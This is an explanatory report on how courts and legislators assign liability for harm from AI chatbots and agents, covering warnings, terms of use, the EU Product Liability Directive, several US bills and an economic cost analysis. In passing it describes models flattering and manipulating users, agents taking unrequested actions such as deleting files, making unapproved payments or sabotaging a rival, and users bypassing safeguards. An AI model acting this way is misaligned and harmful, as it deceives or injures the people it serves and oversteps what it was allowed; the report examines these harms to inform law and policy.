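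The act would not help Daniel's sister, since nobody discriminated against her. It also excludes consumer chat tools that are not meant for important decisions of this kind, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*. A legislature could extend this approach to physical injuries, but it would have to decide who bears the loss when one company can't pay. If each company owed only its own share and the wellness company went bankrupt, the sister would lose half her award.

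## Do warnings and terms of use reduce a developer's liability?

Suppose the chatbot that praised Daniel's tea had shown a warning under every answer that AI can make mistakes and that users should check important information. The company would cite that warning against every claim he brought, but it would help more against some claims than others.

### What a warning does in court

An adequate warning defeats a claim for failure to warn. Courts consider how prominent the warning was, whether it described the danger and its seriousness, and whether users saw it in time to act. A general warning that the model can make mistakes would probably be inadequate for a user deciding whether to stop taking blood pressure tablets, because it mentions neither the tablets nor the risk of a stroke.

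A warning can also make the user's reliance look unreasonable, which defeats a claim for negligent misrepresentation and helped OpenAI win *Walters*. If the claim survives, a jury can still assign the user part of the fault for ignoring the warning.

A warning is much weaker protection against a design claim. Under an official comment to the 1965 Restatement, a seller could assume that users would read and heed its warnings, and a product was not defective if it was safe for users who did. The American Law Institute changed its position in 1998. *Remove Child Before Washing* quotes the newer comment, under which warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". If a warning would leave much of a risk in place, a manufacturer that can reasonably design the risk out of the product must do so.

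The Texas Supreme Court followed the newer comment in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic mounted a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim. According to FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability*, he had seen a prominent label that warned against this and showed an exploding tyre throwing a person into the air. The tyre exploded and left him with permanent brain damage. He won despite the warning because other manufacturers were already using a safer design.

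*Danger Is My Business* (Ausness, 2014) sets out the opposing interest, that personal autonomy includes the right to buy dangerous products. This has some force for a chatbot that discusses drug doses frankly with adults who want it to, but none for Daniel's sister, who made no such choice.

The 1998 comment also gives developers a good defence when no reasonable design would remove a risk, because an adequate warning is then normally enough. Nobody knows how to build a model that never produces false statements, so a clear warning may be all the law requires for occasional errors. A warning protects a developer much less when a fix was available, such as giving less weight to users' thumbs-up ratings in training.

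### Obvious dangers and expert readers

A seller doesn't have to warn about an obvious danger, such as the sharpness of a knife. Developers could argue that chatbots' mistakes are an obvious danger too. In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 American adults, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). But a particular mistake isn't obvious in the way a knife's sharpness is, because a wrong drug dose looks just like a right one. Even when a danger is obvious, in most states that isn't a complete defence to a claim that the product was defectively designed.

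Under the learned-intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription drug can usually warn the doctor instead of the patient, because the doctor understands the warning and chooses the treatment. A developer that supplies a model to a hospital might argue for a similar rule. The argument doesn't work for a consumer chatbot, because people use it without a doctor's involvement, as Bowen Wan did with ChatGPT.

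The rule assumes that experts catch errors, but the evidence for that is mixed. In an experiment described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, AI explanations raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong, while physicians' accuracy held steady. But in a trial reported by NEJM Clinician of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, those who received ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly worse than those who received correct ones.

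California has a related rule for business buyers. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, the state's supreme court held that a supplier can rely on the buyer to warn people downstream. The supplier must have warned the buyer or known that the buyer understood the danger, and must also have had good reason to trust the buyer to pass the warning on. A developer could use this rule if it told the pharmacy in the earlier example about its model's weaknesses with drug interactions, but it would have more trouble if it buried that warning in a long technical document.

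### Whom the terms of use bind

Terms of use are a contract, so they bind only people who agree to them. Daniel's sister never agreed, and neither did the victims at Florida State University. But a warning to Daniel could weaken his sister's claim for negligent misrepresentation, because that claim depends on whether Daniel reasonably relied on the chatbot.

Terms of use also protect developers from users' claims less than their wording suggests. Under the 1998 Restatement, a seller's disclaimers and a buyer's waivers don't bar product liability claims for bodily injury from a new product. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's supreme court refused to enforce a release from negligence that a hospital had required a patient to sign on admission. Some statutes restrict waivers further, and minors can usually cancel their contracts. Terms matter more when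 the loss is financial or when they require arbitration, as in Jeffery Battle's case. A company can also cite a user's breach of its terms as evidence that the user was at fault, as OpenAI has done in *Raine*.

### How often do models give medical warnings?

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked 17 models the same 500 medical questions, three times each. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from 2022 models and 0.97% from 2025 models.

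The only 2022 model tested was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on medication safety. Disclaimers were therefore already rare on questions like Wan's. Sharma and colleagues also counted only explicit statements about the model's limits, such as that it was not qualified to give medical advice, and did not count advice to consult a physician. Their figures for medical images are less convincing. They report a fall from 19.6% to 1.05%, but one of their four 2025 models gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type, which would put a simple average across the four models near 10%.

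Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) counted referrals to a doctor and got nearly the opposite result. For *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, they collected 908 answers from four models in July 2025, and 97% told the user to consult a professional. The advice was stronger for more urgent questions. But all the questions came from people with undiagnosed symptoms who had not yet seen a doctor in person, so a referral was the natural answer.

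Results for images vary even more. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, GPT-4o gave disclaimers in 96.9% of its answers about hip X-rays, while Sharma and colleagues found them in at most 12% of its answers about mammograms. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 on low back pain. Each model gave disclaimers in at least 84% of its text answers and in none of its answers about images, though each was asked only five image questions.

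Plaintiffs and defendants can therefore each cite a study that supports their side. How often a model gives disclaimers matters less than whether it gives them when its answer is dangerous. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* found almost no correlation between DeepSeek R1's disclaimers and how often its answers were potentially harmful. These tests also don't address Scott Winters' complaint that the disclaimers faded over months of conversation.

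### Do people act on warnings?

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases. For each case, students chose a diagnosis and then saw an argument for the other one, attributed to ChatGPT. Some students, chosen at random, also saw ChatGPT's standard warning. Those who saw the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't. The students were already sceptical of ChatGPT, so the warning had little room to reduce ChatGPT's influence, and the sample was too small to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

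More detailed warnings can backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people eight hard medical questions and showed them AI answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no information about the model's uncertainty. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or highlighting on uncertain words.

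None of these displays made people more accurate. Highlighting words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Scoring each step cut link-clicking from 55.7% to 31.8%, perhaps because participants relied on the scores instead of checking. Models are often overconfident, so more accurate scores might work better.

Warnings about sycophancy have done no better at changing behaviour. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take the user's side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. That is discouraging for laws such as California's SB 243, which relies partly on such reminders.

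Two stronger banners warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and one added that this harms relationships and well-being. Both slightly reduced trust in the chatbot, but neither reliably made people less convinced that they were right or more willing to repair the relationship. The results don't rule out a small benefit. Each person had only one short conversation, but a banner seems unlikely to work better after months of flattery.

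Both sides in a lawsuit could use these results. Plaintiffs who claim a failure to warn usually benefit from a presumption that the victim would have heeded a better warning. *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation* argues that without this presumption, sellers would have too little incentive to warn. A company could try to rebut the presumption with Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, but doing so would concede that warnings leave the danger in place, and the 1998 comment requires a safer design in that case. In manipulation cases, this concession would probably help plaintiffs more than losing the presumption would hurt them.

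### How liability shapes the small print

On October 29, 2025, OpenAI changed its usage policies to prohibit "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reports that this was not a ban on ChatGPT giving legal advice, though some lawyers celebrated it as one. ChatGPT still drafted contracts on request, and OpenAI said it had not changed the model's behaviour. The law firm Baker Donelson read the change as an attempt to limit liability. OpenAI did not respond when Bloomberg Government asked about its intent.

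That rule was in force when Wan planned her taper in January 2026. OpenAI could argue that she broke it by asking for a personal schedule. Her parents could reply that OpenAI recognised the danger and wrote a rule against such requests, but didn't stop the model from supplying the schedule. Their argument is better because OpenAI, not Wan, controlled the model.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, instead prohibit "building or offering AI tools" that give others such advice without a professional's involvement. Someone asking about their own tablets no longer seems to break the rule, but the pharmacy would unless it involved a pharmacist. This is an improvement, since a pharmacy can have a pharmacist review answers. Anthropic has also clarified its requirements for high-risk uses in health and finance, according to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026).

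Marketing can undo a warning. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis* (1973), a woman died after taking an antibiotic whose label warned of a rare and often fatal blood disorder. California's supreme court held that a jury could find that the company had promoted the drug so heavily that it cancelled out the warnings. Plaintiffs could make the same argument against OpenAI, which offers consumer health products while insisting that ChatGPT is no substitute for a doctor. When the 2025 policy came out, the head of OpenAI's health AI team wrote that ChatGPT would "continue to be a great resource" for understanding legal and health information. The statement doesn't contradict the policy, but users are more likely to remember the encouragement than the restriction.

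Liability can also produce too many warnings, because each plaintiff complains about one missing warning and nobody sues over the excess. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* explains that adding a warning costs very little, so leaving one out easily looks negligent after an accident, yet too many warnings can confuse users or teach them to ignore all of them. In *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products* (1988), a worker burned in a propane fire argued that the label should have been more detailed. A federal appeals court rejected his claim, partly because every added item makes the others harder to notice.

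Kelley and colleagues advise against vague, repeated notices because respondents disliked them and preferred instructions to check the AI's output. Some of these researchers work for Google, which has an interest in gentler warnings, and people may like an instruction without following it. Still, most respondents already knew that AI makes mistakes, so they would learn little from repeated reminders.

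### What a useful warning would contain

A warning is most likely to work when the user is about to make a decision and can ask someone first, as with a drug dose. Wan's chatbot could have put a warning directly above the schedule, telling her not to start it until the doctor who prescribed lamotrigine had approved it, because stopping the drug can cause dangerous seizures. It could also have told her when to call an ambulance, and repeated the warning when she reported symptoms.

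Readers need to know where a claim about a named person came from. A specific warning, such as "I could not open this link, so this summary is not based on the document", is much more useful to them than a general notice about errors. The warning protects the person only if the reader takes it seriously.

No warning text has yet been shown to protect someone whom a chatbot is manipulating. A warning might do more if it went to a minor's parent, or to a contact whom an adult user chose in advance, though the user would lose some privacy. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest changing the model's replies, for example by having it ask questions before it validates the user. Asking Daniel what his doctor had said about the tea would have helped him more than any banner.

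A warning is pointless when the user wants to hurt someone, and the victim never sees it. But a developer can usefully warn deployers about which safeguards users have bypassed and whether further training weakens those safeguards, so that a company hosting the model knows what to monitor.

For an AI agent, the confirmation step that Yao recommends can double as a warning if it is specific. Before committing Sebastian Heyneman to a payment, his agent could have told him the amount, the recipient, and whether he could cancel. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents with rules that users set and a separate check before the agents act. If an agent asks for approval forty times a day, its user will soon approve every request without reading it, so the agent should ask only about steps that are costly or hard to reverse. The user's approval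 also doesn't bind a stranger whose files the agent deletes.

Developers can also warn people after a harmful conversation. The 1998 Restatement requires a seller to warn after a sale if it learns of a substantial risk and can identify and reach the people affected, and if the danger justifies the cost of warning them. A tyre maker often doesn't know who owns its tyres, but OpenAI can message its account holders. Where it still has the logs, it could find users who received dangerous advice from a faulty model and tell them what was wrong with the advice.

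## Which laws and bills treat failures differently?

Judges have had to decide chatbot cases using rules made for tyres, auditors and mushroom guides. Legislators can write new rules, but few have written ones that distinguish between types of failure. In the European Union, the outcome depends mainly on what kind of damage the victim suffered. Under American bills, it depends on what the company did, who was using the model, or how many people were hurt. All of these tests still lead to different treatment for different types of failure, but they do so indirectly and sometimes with odd results.

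### Europe's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. It replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026. The directive counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use through the cloud, and treats the software's developer as the manufacturer. American courts are still arguing about whether software is a product.

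Individuals, but not companies, can claim for death, personal injury and medically recognised damage to psychological health. They can also claim for damaged property, unless they used it exclusively for work, and for destroyed or corrupted data that they did not use for work. They can recover financial losses that result from any of these, such as wages lost after a stroke. Pure economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not enough by themselves, though victims may have claims under other national laws.

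A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the company refuses. It also presumes a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect.

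Another presumption, which may matter more for AI, applies when technical complexity makes a defect or a causal link excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure. The claimant then has to show only that the defect or link is likely, and the court will presume it. The recitals of the European Union's directive, which explain it and guide courts, give machine learning as an example of such complexity. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The company can rebut all these presumptions.

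To some extent, these rules only give European claimants advantages that American ones already have. American plaintiffs can demand a company's documents before trial and usually need to prove only that their account is more likely true than not. Many European courts require a higher degree of probability and order less disclosure.

### How the directive would treat each failure

Wrong advice is the hardest failure to classify, because the recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book. In *VI v. Krone-Verlag* (2021), decided under the old rules, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours, when it should have said two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, and the EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product.

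A chatbot's wrong answer can probably be evidence that the software is defective, though the answer is not itself a product. The recitals accept that the traffic data supplied to a navigation system can be a component of a product, as can a service that monitors a user's health through a device's sensors, and both can do harm by giving someone wrong information. A developer would argue that a dosing schedule from a chatbot is also just information, and the Court of Justice may have to decide.

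If Bowen Wan's parents could sue under the directive, OpenAI's warnings would help it less, because a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. But the parents couldn't rely only on the existence of newer models, because a better product on the market doesn't by itself prove that an older one was defective.

OpenAI could also try the development-risk defence, which excuses a manufacturer if the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. That defence fits hallucinations badly because they are well known, and it doesn't excuse a known defect just because nobody can fix it. A developer would do better to argue that the public isn't entitled to expect a chatbot to be right every time.

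The directive mostly does not cover false statements about people, because damage to a reputation is not on its list of compensable harms. Wolf River Electric could not claim under it at all, because it is a company and lost only money.

Victims of manipulation gain the most. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that ChatGPT drove them into psychosis, which would count as damage even without a physical injury. Distress that a doctor would not diagnose as a condition still would not count. Foreseeable use includes the predictable behaviour of children, which would weaken an argument like OpenAI's in *Raine* that the user disguised his intentions.

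The AI Act, the EU's main AI regulation, might also help claimants because it bans certain manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. If a court treated the ban as a product safety requirement, it would presume that a product that breached the ban was defective. However, the ban covers "purposefully" manipulative techniques, so a developer could argue that its model became sycophantic by accident.

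The directive also helps victims of misuse, because a third party's wrongdoing doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also caused the damage. If a Hungarian court found a chatbot defective because it had helped plan a shooting, the developer would owe the victims full compensation, even though the gunman was mostly to blame. The victims would first have to show that the public is entitled to expect a chatbot to refuse that kind of help, which is easier if the user had announced his plan than if he had asked ordinary questions. Under the same rule, the carelessness of Daniel, the tea drinker, would not reduce his sister's award.

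The directive makes manufacturers liable for unrequested actions, but only for some kinds of damage. Under its recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. But ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, not for lost money, and that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. If an agent wiped someone's family photos, its developer could have to pay to recover them. The directive would not make the developer pay if an agent wiped a shop's customer records or bought an unwanted sponsorship in Davos.

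Hugging Face could not use the directive either, because it is a company. If the agents had injured a person, the claim would depend on where OpenAI ran them. The directive can cover software that a developer makes for its own use, which American product liability generally does not. But it does so only if the developer puts the software into service in the EU in the course of business, and it is unclear whether running a safety test counts as doing so.

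Companies can't use contracts to limit their liability under the directive, and member states can't cap it. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a business that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects. Developers that publish a model's weights for commercial reasons probably can't rely on the exemption.

### How far countries have adopted it

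People generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has put it into national law. For the Product Liability Directive, the deadline is December 9, 2026. By about August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven, including France, had taken first steps, and Spain, Portugal, Greece, Luxembourg and Malta had made no known progress. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but that may not be enough for software to count as a product.

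National versions of the directive will also differ. Finland doesn't allow the development-risk defence, while Germany mostly keeps it. Reed Smith adds that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that might make the presumption for complex cases easier to use, and that courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this.

### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive, on negligence and other claims based on fault. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a duty of care and that an AI system's output had caused the damage, courts could have presumed that the breach led to the output. Gabriel Weil considers that link one of the hardest to prove in American negligence cases. The directive would also have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems.

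The proposal differed from the Product Liability Directive mainly in who could claim and for what. Companies as well as people could have used it, for any loss that their national law compensates. Hugging Face might have benefited, but it would still have needed to prove carelessness, and its chances would have depended on the country, since French law generally compensates financial harm caused by carelessness and German law usually doesn't. The proposal would have done less for users of ordinary chatbots, because most of these are not high-risk systems. For systems that are not high-risk, the disclosure rule would not have applied, and courts would have presumed causation only where proving it was excessively difficult.

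The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants the rules to cover testing and development, which would fill the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. Sam Altman has suggested a framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, argued for a new European approach in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) and discussed how hard it is to assign responsibility along the AI supply chain.

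Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member of the European Parliament, argued that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. That is a good argument against more safety rules but a poor one against liability rules, because fines under the AI Act don't go to victims.

### The AI LEAD Act

In the United States, a bill sponsored by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI systems. The *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* lists four claims against developers: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and supplying a defective or unreasonably dangerous product.

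The bill therefore distinguishes by what the developer did wrong. Design claims suit manipulation best, since plaintiffs already blame features such as memory and reward signals. The bill also counts emotional distress as harm, which would help people who have no claim under *Garcia*. Warning claims suit wrong advice. Sebastian Heyneman could bring a warranty claim if the company had promised that its agent would ask before spending money. The bill has no separate claim for misuse, so victims would probably have to challenge the design of the model's safeguards.

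Deployers are liable in the same way as developers only if they substantially modify the system or intentionally misuse it "contrary to its intended use". If the pharmacy in the earlier example had offered the model unchanged, the court would dismiss the pharmacy from the federal case as long as the developer was present and solvent. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the pharmacy would take its place and could try to recover the money later. This protects victims when the developer is foreign or insolvent, but a small shop could have to pay for a defect it had no way of finding. The misuse exception is also hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no single intended use.

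Courts could not enforce contract terms that waive rights under the act, restrict where or how people can sue, or unreasonably limit liability. This rule might cover arbitration clauses like the one that kept Jeffery Battle's claim against Microsoft out of court. Durbin and Hawley describe the act as covering harm to businesses as well as consumers, but only individuals, classes of individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue under it. A company such as Hugging Face might have to persuade an attorney general to bring its case.

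The act would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the injury happened earlier. States could keep stronger protections. The bill has not passed, and if it doesn't before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, would place more of the burden on developers. The developer of a frontier model would still count as its manufacturer unless a third party altered it "substantially and unforeseeably". Fine-tuning is usually foreseeable, so the developer could still be liable for a model that a wellness company had fine-tuned on bad health articles. The AI LEAD Act would treat the wellness company as a developer too. The model bill would also void contracts that pass a frontier developer's liability to its business customers, much as Colorado's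 law does for discrimination.

### Professional users and professional advice

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. Under the text on Congress.wiki, a developer could not be sued for an AI product's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, used the product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish and update information about the model, including its known limitations, its failure modes and the fields it is suitable for. The developer would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or engaged in wilful misconduct. The trade news site PYMNTS reports that the bill would override state liability rules.

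If a doctor had asked ChatGPT for Wan's schedule and passed it on unchecked, Wan's parents could, under the bill, sue the doctor for malpractice but not OpenAI. The bill would not affect their actual case because Wan asked ChatGPT herself. The bill mostly concerns false output, and it is unclear whether an "error" includes a model flattering a doctor into a bad diagnosis or an agent filing a document that its lawyer never approved.

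The bill's approach resembles the learned-intermediary rule for drugs and has the same weakness, since experts don't reliably catch errors. Disclosure would be useful, but if a careless developer harmed a patient, compensation would depend entirely on whether the doctor was at fault and insured. The bill has not become law and will lapse in January.

New York's Senate Bill 7263 covers cases where no professional is involved. It would make a chatbot's operator liable for advice that only a licensed professional could lawfully give, in fields such as medicine and law. The operator could not avoid liability by telling users they are talking to a machine. Someone in Scott Winters' position would no longer need to rely on negligence per se, but a court would still have to decide when an answer amounts to practising medicine. The bill exempts developers that only license their technology to an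 operator, so the pharmacy would be liable rather than the developer. OpenAI would be liable for ChatGPT because it runs the service itself. A Senate committee approved the bill in early 2026, but it is not known to have become law.

Other states have gone further, but only in mental health. Illinois banned AI therapy without a licensed professional in August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, and Nevada has a similar ban. Regulators enforce these laws, and the fines don't compensate patients. California's SB 243 lets injured users sue, but it covers companion chatbots, not professional advice.

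### Harm that no human intended

Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, from 2025, comes closest to a rule for a single failure type. It would make a developer strictly liable to people who were not using the model when the model did something that would be a tort or crime if a human did it, and the user neither intended nor could reasonably have anticipated it. Injured people would not have to prove that anyone intended the harm, as hacking laws generally require, which makes those laws hard to use against AI agents. The bill would not cover misuse, where the user means to cause harm, or most manipulation, because the victim is usually the user. A Senate committee held the bill for further study, which in Rhode Island usually means it will not advance.

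The bill would still leave courts with difficult cases. If a user told an agent to win a contest by any means and it sabotaged a rival, the developer would say that the user should have expected something like that. Companies and users would have an incentive to describe the same instruction differently.

In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which she can still revise before introducing it as a bill. The draft covers harm that developers' agents cause, according to Trahan's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. Like the SAFE AI Act, it would apparently help third parties such as Hugging Face but not users such as Heyneman.

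The Hawley and Murphy bill that Graham describes covers only hacking, and California's AB 316 removes a defence without creating a new claim.

In *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, although experts doubt that current law covers rogue agents. If they are right, relying on lawsuits also requires legislation. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects conflict over who pays. Democrats, who will control Congress from January, are preparing bills on AI companies' liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

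### A shield for the largest harms

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, introduced in 2026, would protect developers of the most expensive models from liability for "critical harms" caused by their models, which include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would qualify if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety protocols and transparency reports. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. The bill is not known to have become law.

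Because of this threshold, the bill would remove the threat of damages for carelessness where a mistake could do the most harm. Suppose a developer carelessly fails to fix a known flaw, and a terrorist uses its model to poison a water supply. The victims could sue for negligence if 99 people were killed or badly injured, but not if 100 were.

Supporters of the Illinois bill can reply that a claim on that scale would bankrupt most companies anyway, and that a shield gives developers a reason to publish their safety plans. But a legislature can limit liability and still compensate victims. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the liability of American nuclear operators but requires them to pay into an insurance system that compensates victims. The Illinois bill has no such system. An EU member state could not pass a similar shield for damage that the Product Liability Directive covers.

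### The texts compared

| Text and status | Basis of distinction | False output | Manipulation | Help with misuse | Unrequested action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive: applies to products marketed after December 8, 2026; many national laws unfinished in August | Kind of damage | Covers injury if the software, not just the information, is defective; excludes damage to reputation | Covers physical and medically recognised psychological injury | Covers injury if the model was defective; attacker's role doesn't reduce the award | Covers injury, private property and private data; excludes pure economic loss and companies' losses |
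| EU AI Liability Directive: withdrawn in 2025 | Fault, and whether the system was high-risk | Easier proof of causation, for any loss national law compensates | Same | Same | Same, including for companies |
| AI LEAD Act: Senate bill, not passed | Developer's conduct | Mainly failure to warn | Mainly defective design | Defective safeguards | Defective design or broken promises |
| RISE Act: Senate bill, not passed | Kind of user | Developer immune if a professional used the tool and the developer made the required disclosures | No change for ordinary users | Little effect | Unclear, even for professional users |
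| CLAIM Act: House discussion draft, October 2026 | Agents, and harm to third parties | Little apparent effect | Little apparent effect | Depends on whether an agent did the harm | Easier for third parties to sue the developer |
| New York S 7263: approved by a committee; not known to be law | Kind of advice | Operator liable for advice that requires a licence | Only if the chatbot acts as a professional, such as a therapist | No effect | Only if the action requires a licence |
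| Rhode Island S 358: held for study in 2025 | Human intent, and whether the victim was the user | Might help third parties, not users | Excludes harm to the user | Excludes harm the user intended | Developer strictly liable to non-users |
| Illinois SB 3444: not known to be law | Scale of harm | Rarely relevant | Rarely relevant | Shields qualifying developers from claims over critical harms | Same |

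## Should the liability rule depend on the type of failure?

Legislators have mostly varied liability by the kind of damage, the kind of user or the size of the disaster. Economists who study accidents start by asking who could have prevented the harm, and at what cost. For them, the best liability rule minimises the total cost of accidents, meaning the harm plus the cost of avoiding it. A rule would fail this test if it prevented every wrong answer by making chatbots useless, or if it let developers skip cheap safeguards.

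### When is a precaution worth its cost?

Judge Learned Hand set out the classic test for carelessness in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). The barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, drifted into a tanker whose propeller tore a hole in it, and sank. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Under Hand's test, leaving out a precaution is careless if the precaution's burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. The barge's owner was partly at fault by that test and could not recover its whole loss.

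Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so economists now compare the cost of each precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. If a safeguard costs $3 million a year and cuts expected harm from $10 million to $5 million, leaving it out is careless. Sharkey applies the same standard to product liability. In theory, this makes producers take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

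The *Anna C*'s owner was both the victim and the careless party. Economists call care two-sided when both the victim and the person who caused the harm could have reduced the risk, and one-sided when only one of them could. When care is two-sided, a rule that always makes the same side pay can leave the other with no financial reason to be careful.

### Wrong advice and manipulation compared

Suppose a chatbot's wrong advice causes $10 million of harm a year, and its manipulation of users causes another $10 million. For each failure, the developer can install a safeguard that costs $3 million a year and halves the harm. Users can also check advice before acting on it, which costs them $1 million in total and prevents 80% of the harm from advice. They can do nothing about manipulation because they don't notice it.

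If users bear the losses from advice, they spend $1 million on checking it and still suffer $2 million of harm, for a total cost of $3 million. The developer rightly does not install its safeguard, which would cost $3 million and prevent only $1 million of the remaining harm. If the developer bears all the losses, users stop checking. The developer then installs the safeguard for $3 million and pays for the remaining $5 million of harm, for a total of $8 million.

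The developer has no reason to install a safeguard against manipulation unless it is liable. The cost is $10 million without liability and $8 million with liability.

| Rule | Advice | Manipulation | Total | Total if users never check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users bear all losses | $3m | $10m | $13m | $20m |
| Developer pays for everything | $8m | $8m | $16m | $16m |
| Graded: users bear losses from advice, developer pays for manipulation | $3m | $8m | $11m | $18m |
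| Negligence, if courts make no mistakes | $3m | $8m | $11m | $16m |

The graded rule works well if users check the model's advice, but a negligence rule applied without error works equally well and needs no grading. A court that applied Hand's formula correctly would not hold the developer liable for harm from advice, because users can prevent most of that harm more cheaply, but it would require the safeguard against manipulation. Strict liability could also reduce the cost of advice to $3 million if users who failed to check lost their claims.

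### When users cannot judge an answer

The example assumes that users know how often the chatbot is wrong and can recognise a wrong answer when they check it. Both assumptions are doubtful. If users think that bad advice does only $1 million of harm a year, they will expect checking to cost $1 million and prevent only $800,000 of harm, so they won't check. Letting users bear the losses from advice then costs $10 million, compared with $8 million if the developer pays (last column of the table), so the graded rule does worse than strict liability for every type of failure.

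Suppose instead that users check but catch only enough errors to prevent 30% of the harm. The total cost is then lowest when both sides take care. The developer spends $3 million, users spend $1 million, and $3.5 million of harm remains, for a total of $7.5 million. A negligence rule can produce this result, because the developer installs the safeguard to avoid liability and users check because they bear the remaining harm. If either side has to bear all the harm, the total is $8 million.

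The example also assumes that damages fully compensate users, which is why they stop checking when the developer pays. If damages covered only half of their losses, users would still check, the developer would skip the safeguard, and the total would fall back to $3 million. The worry that liability makes users careless is therefore much stronger for lost money than for bodily injury, since hardly anyone would risk a stroke because a company would pay damages.

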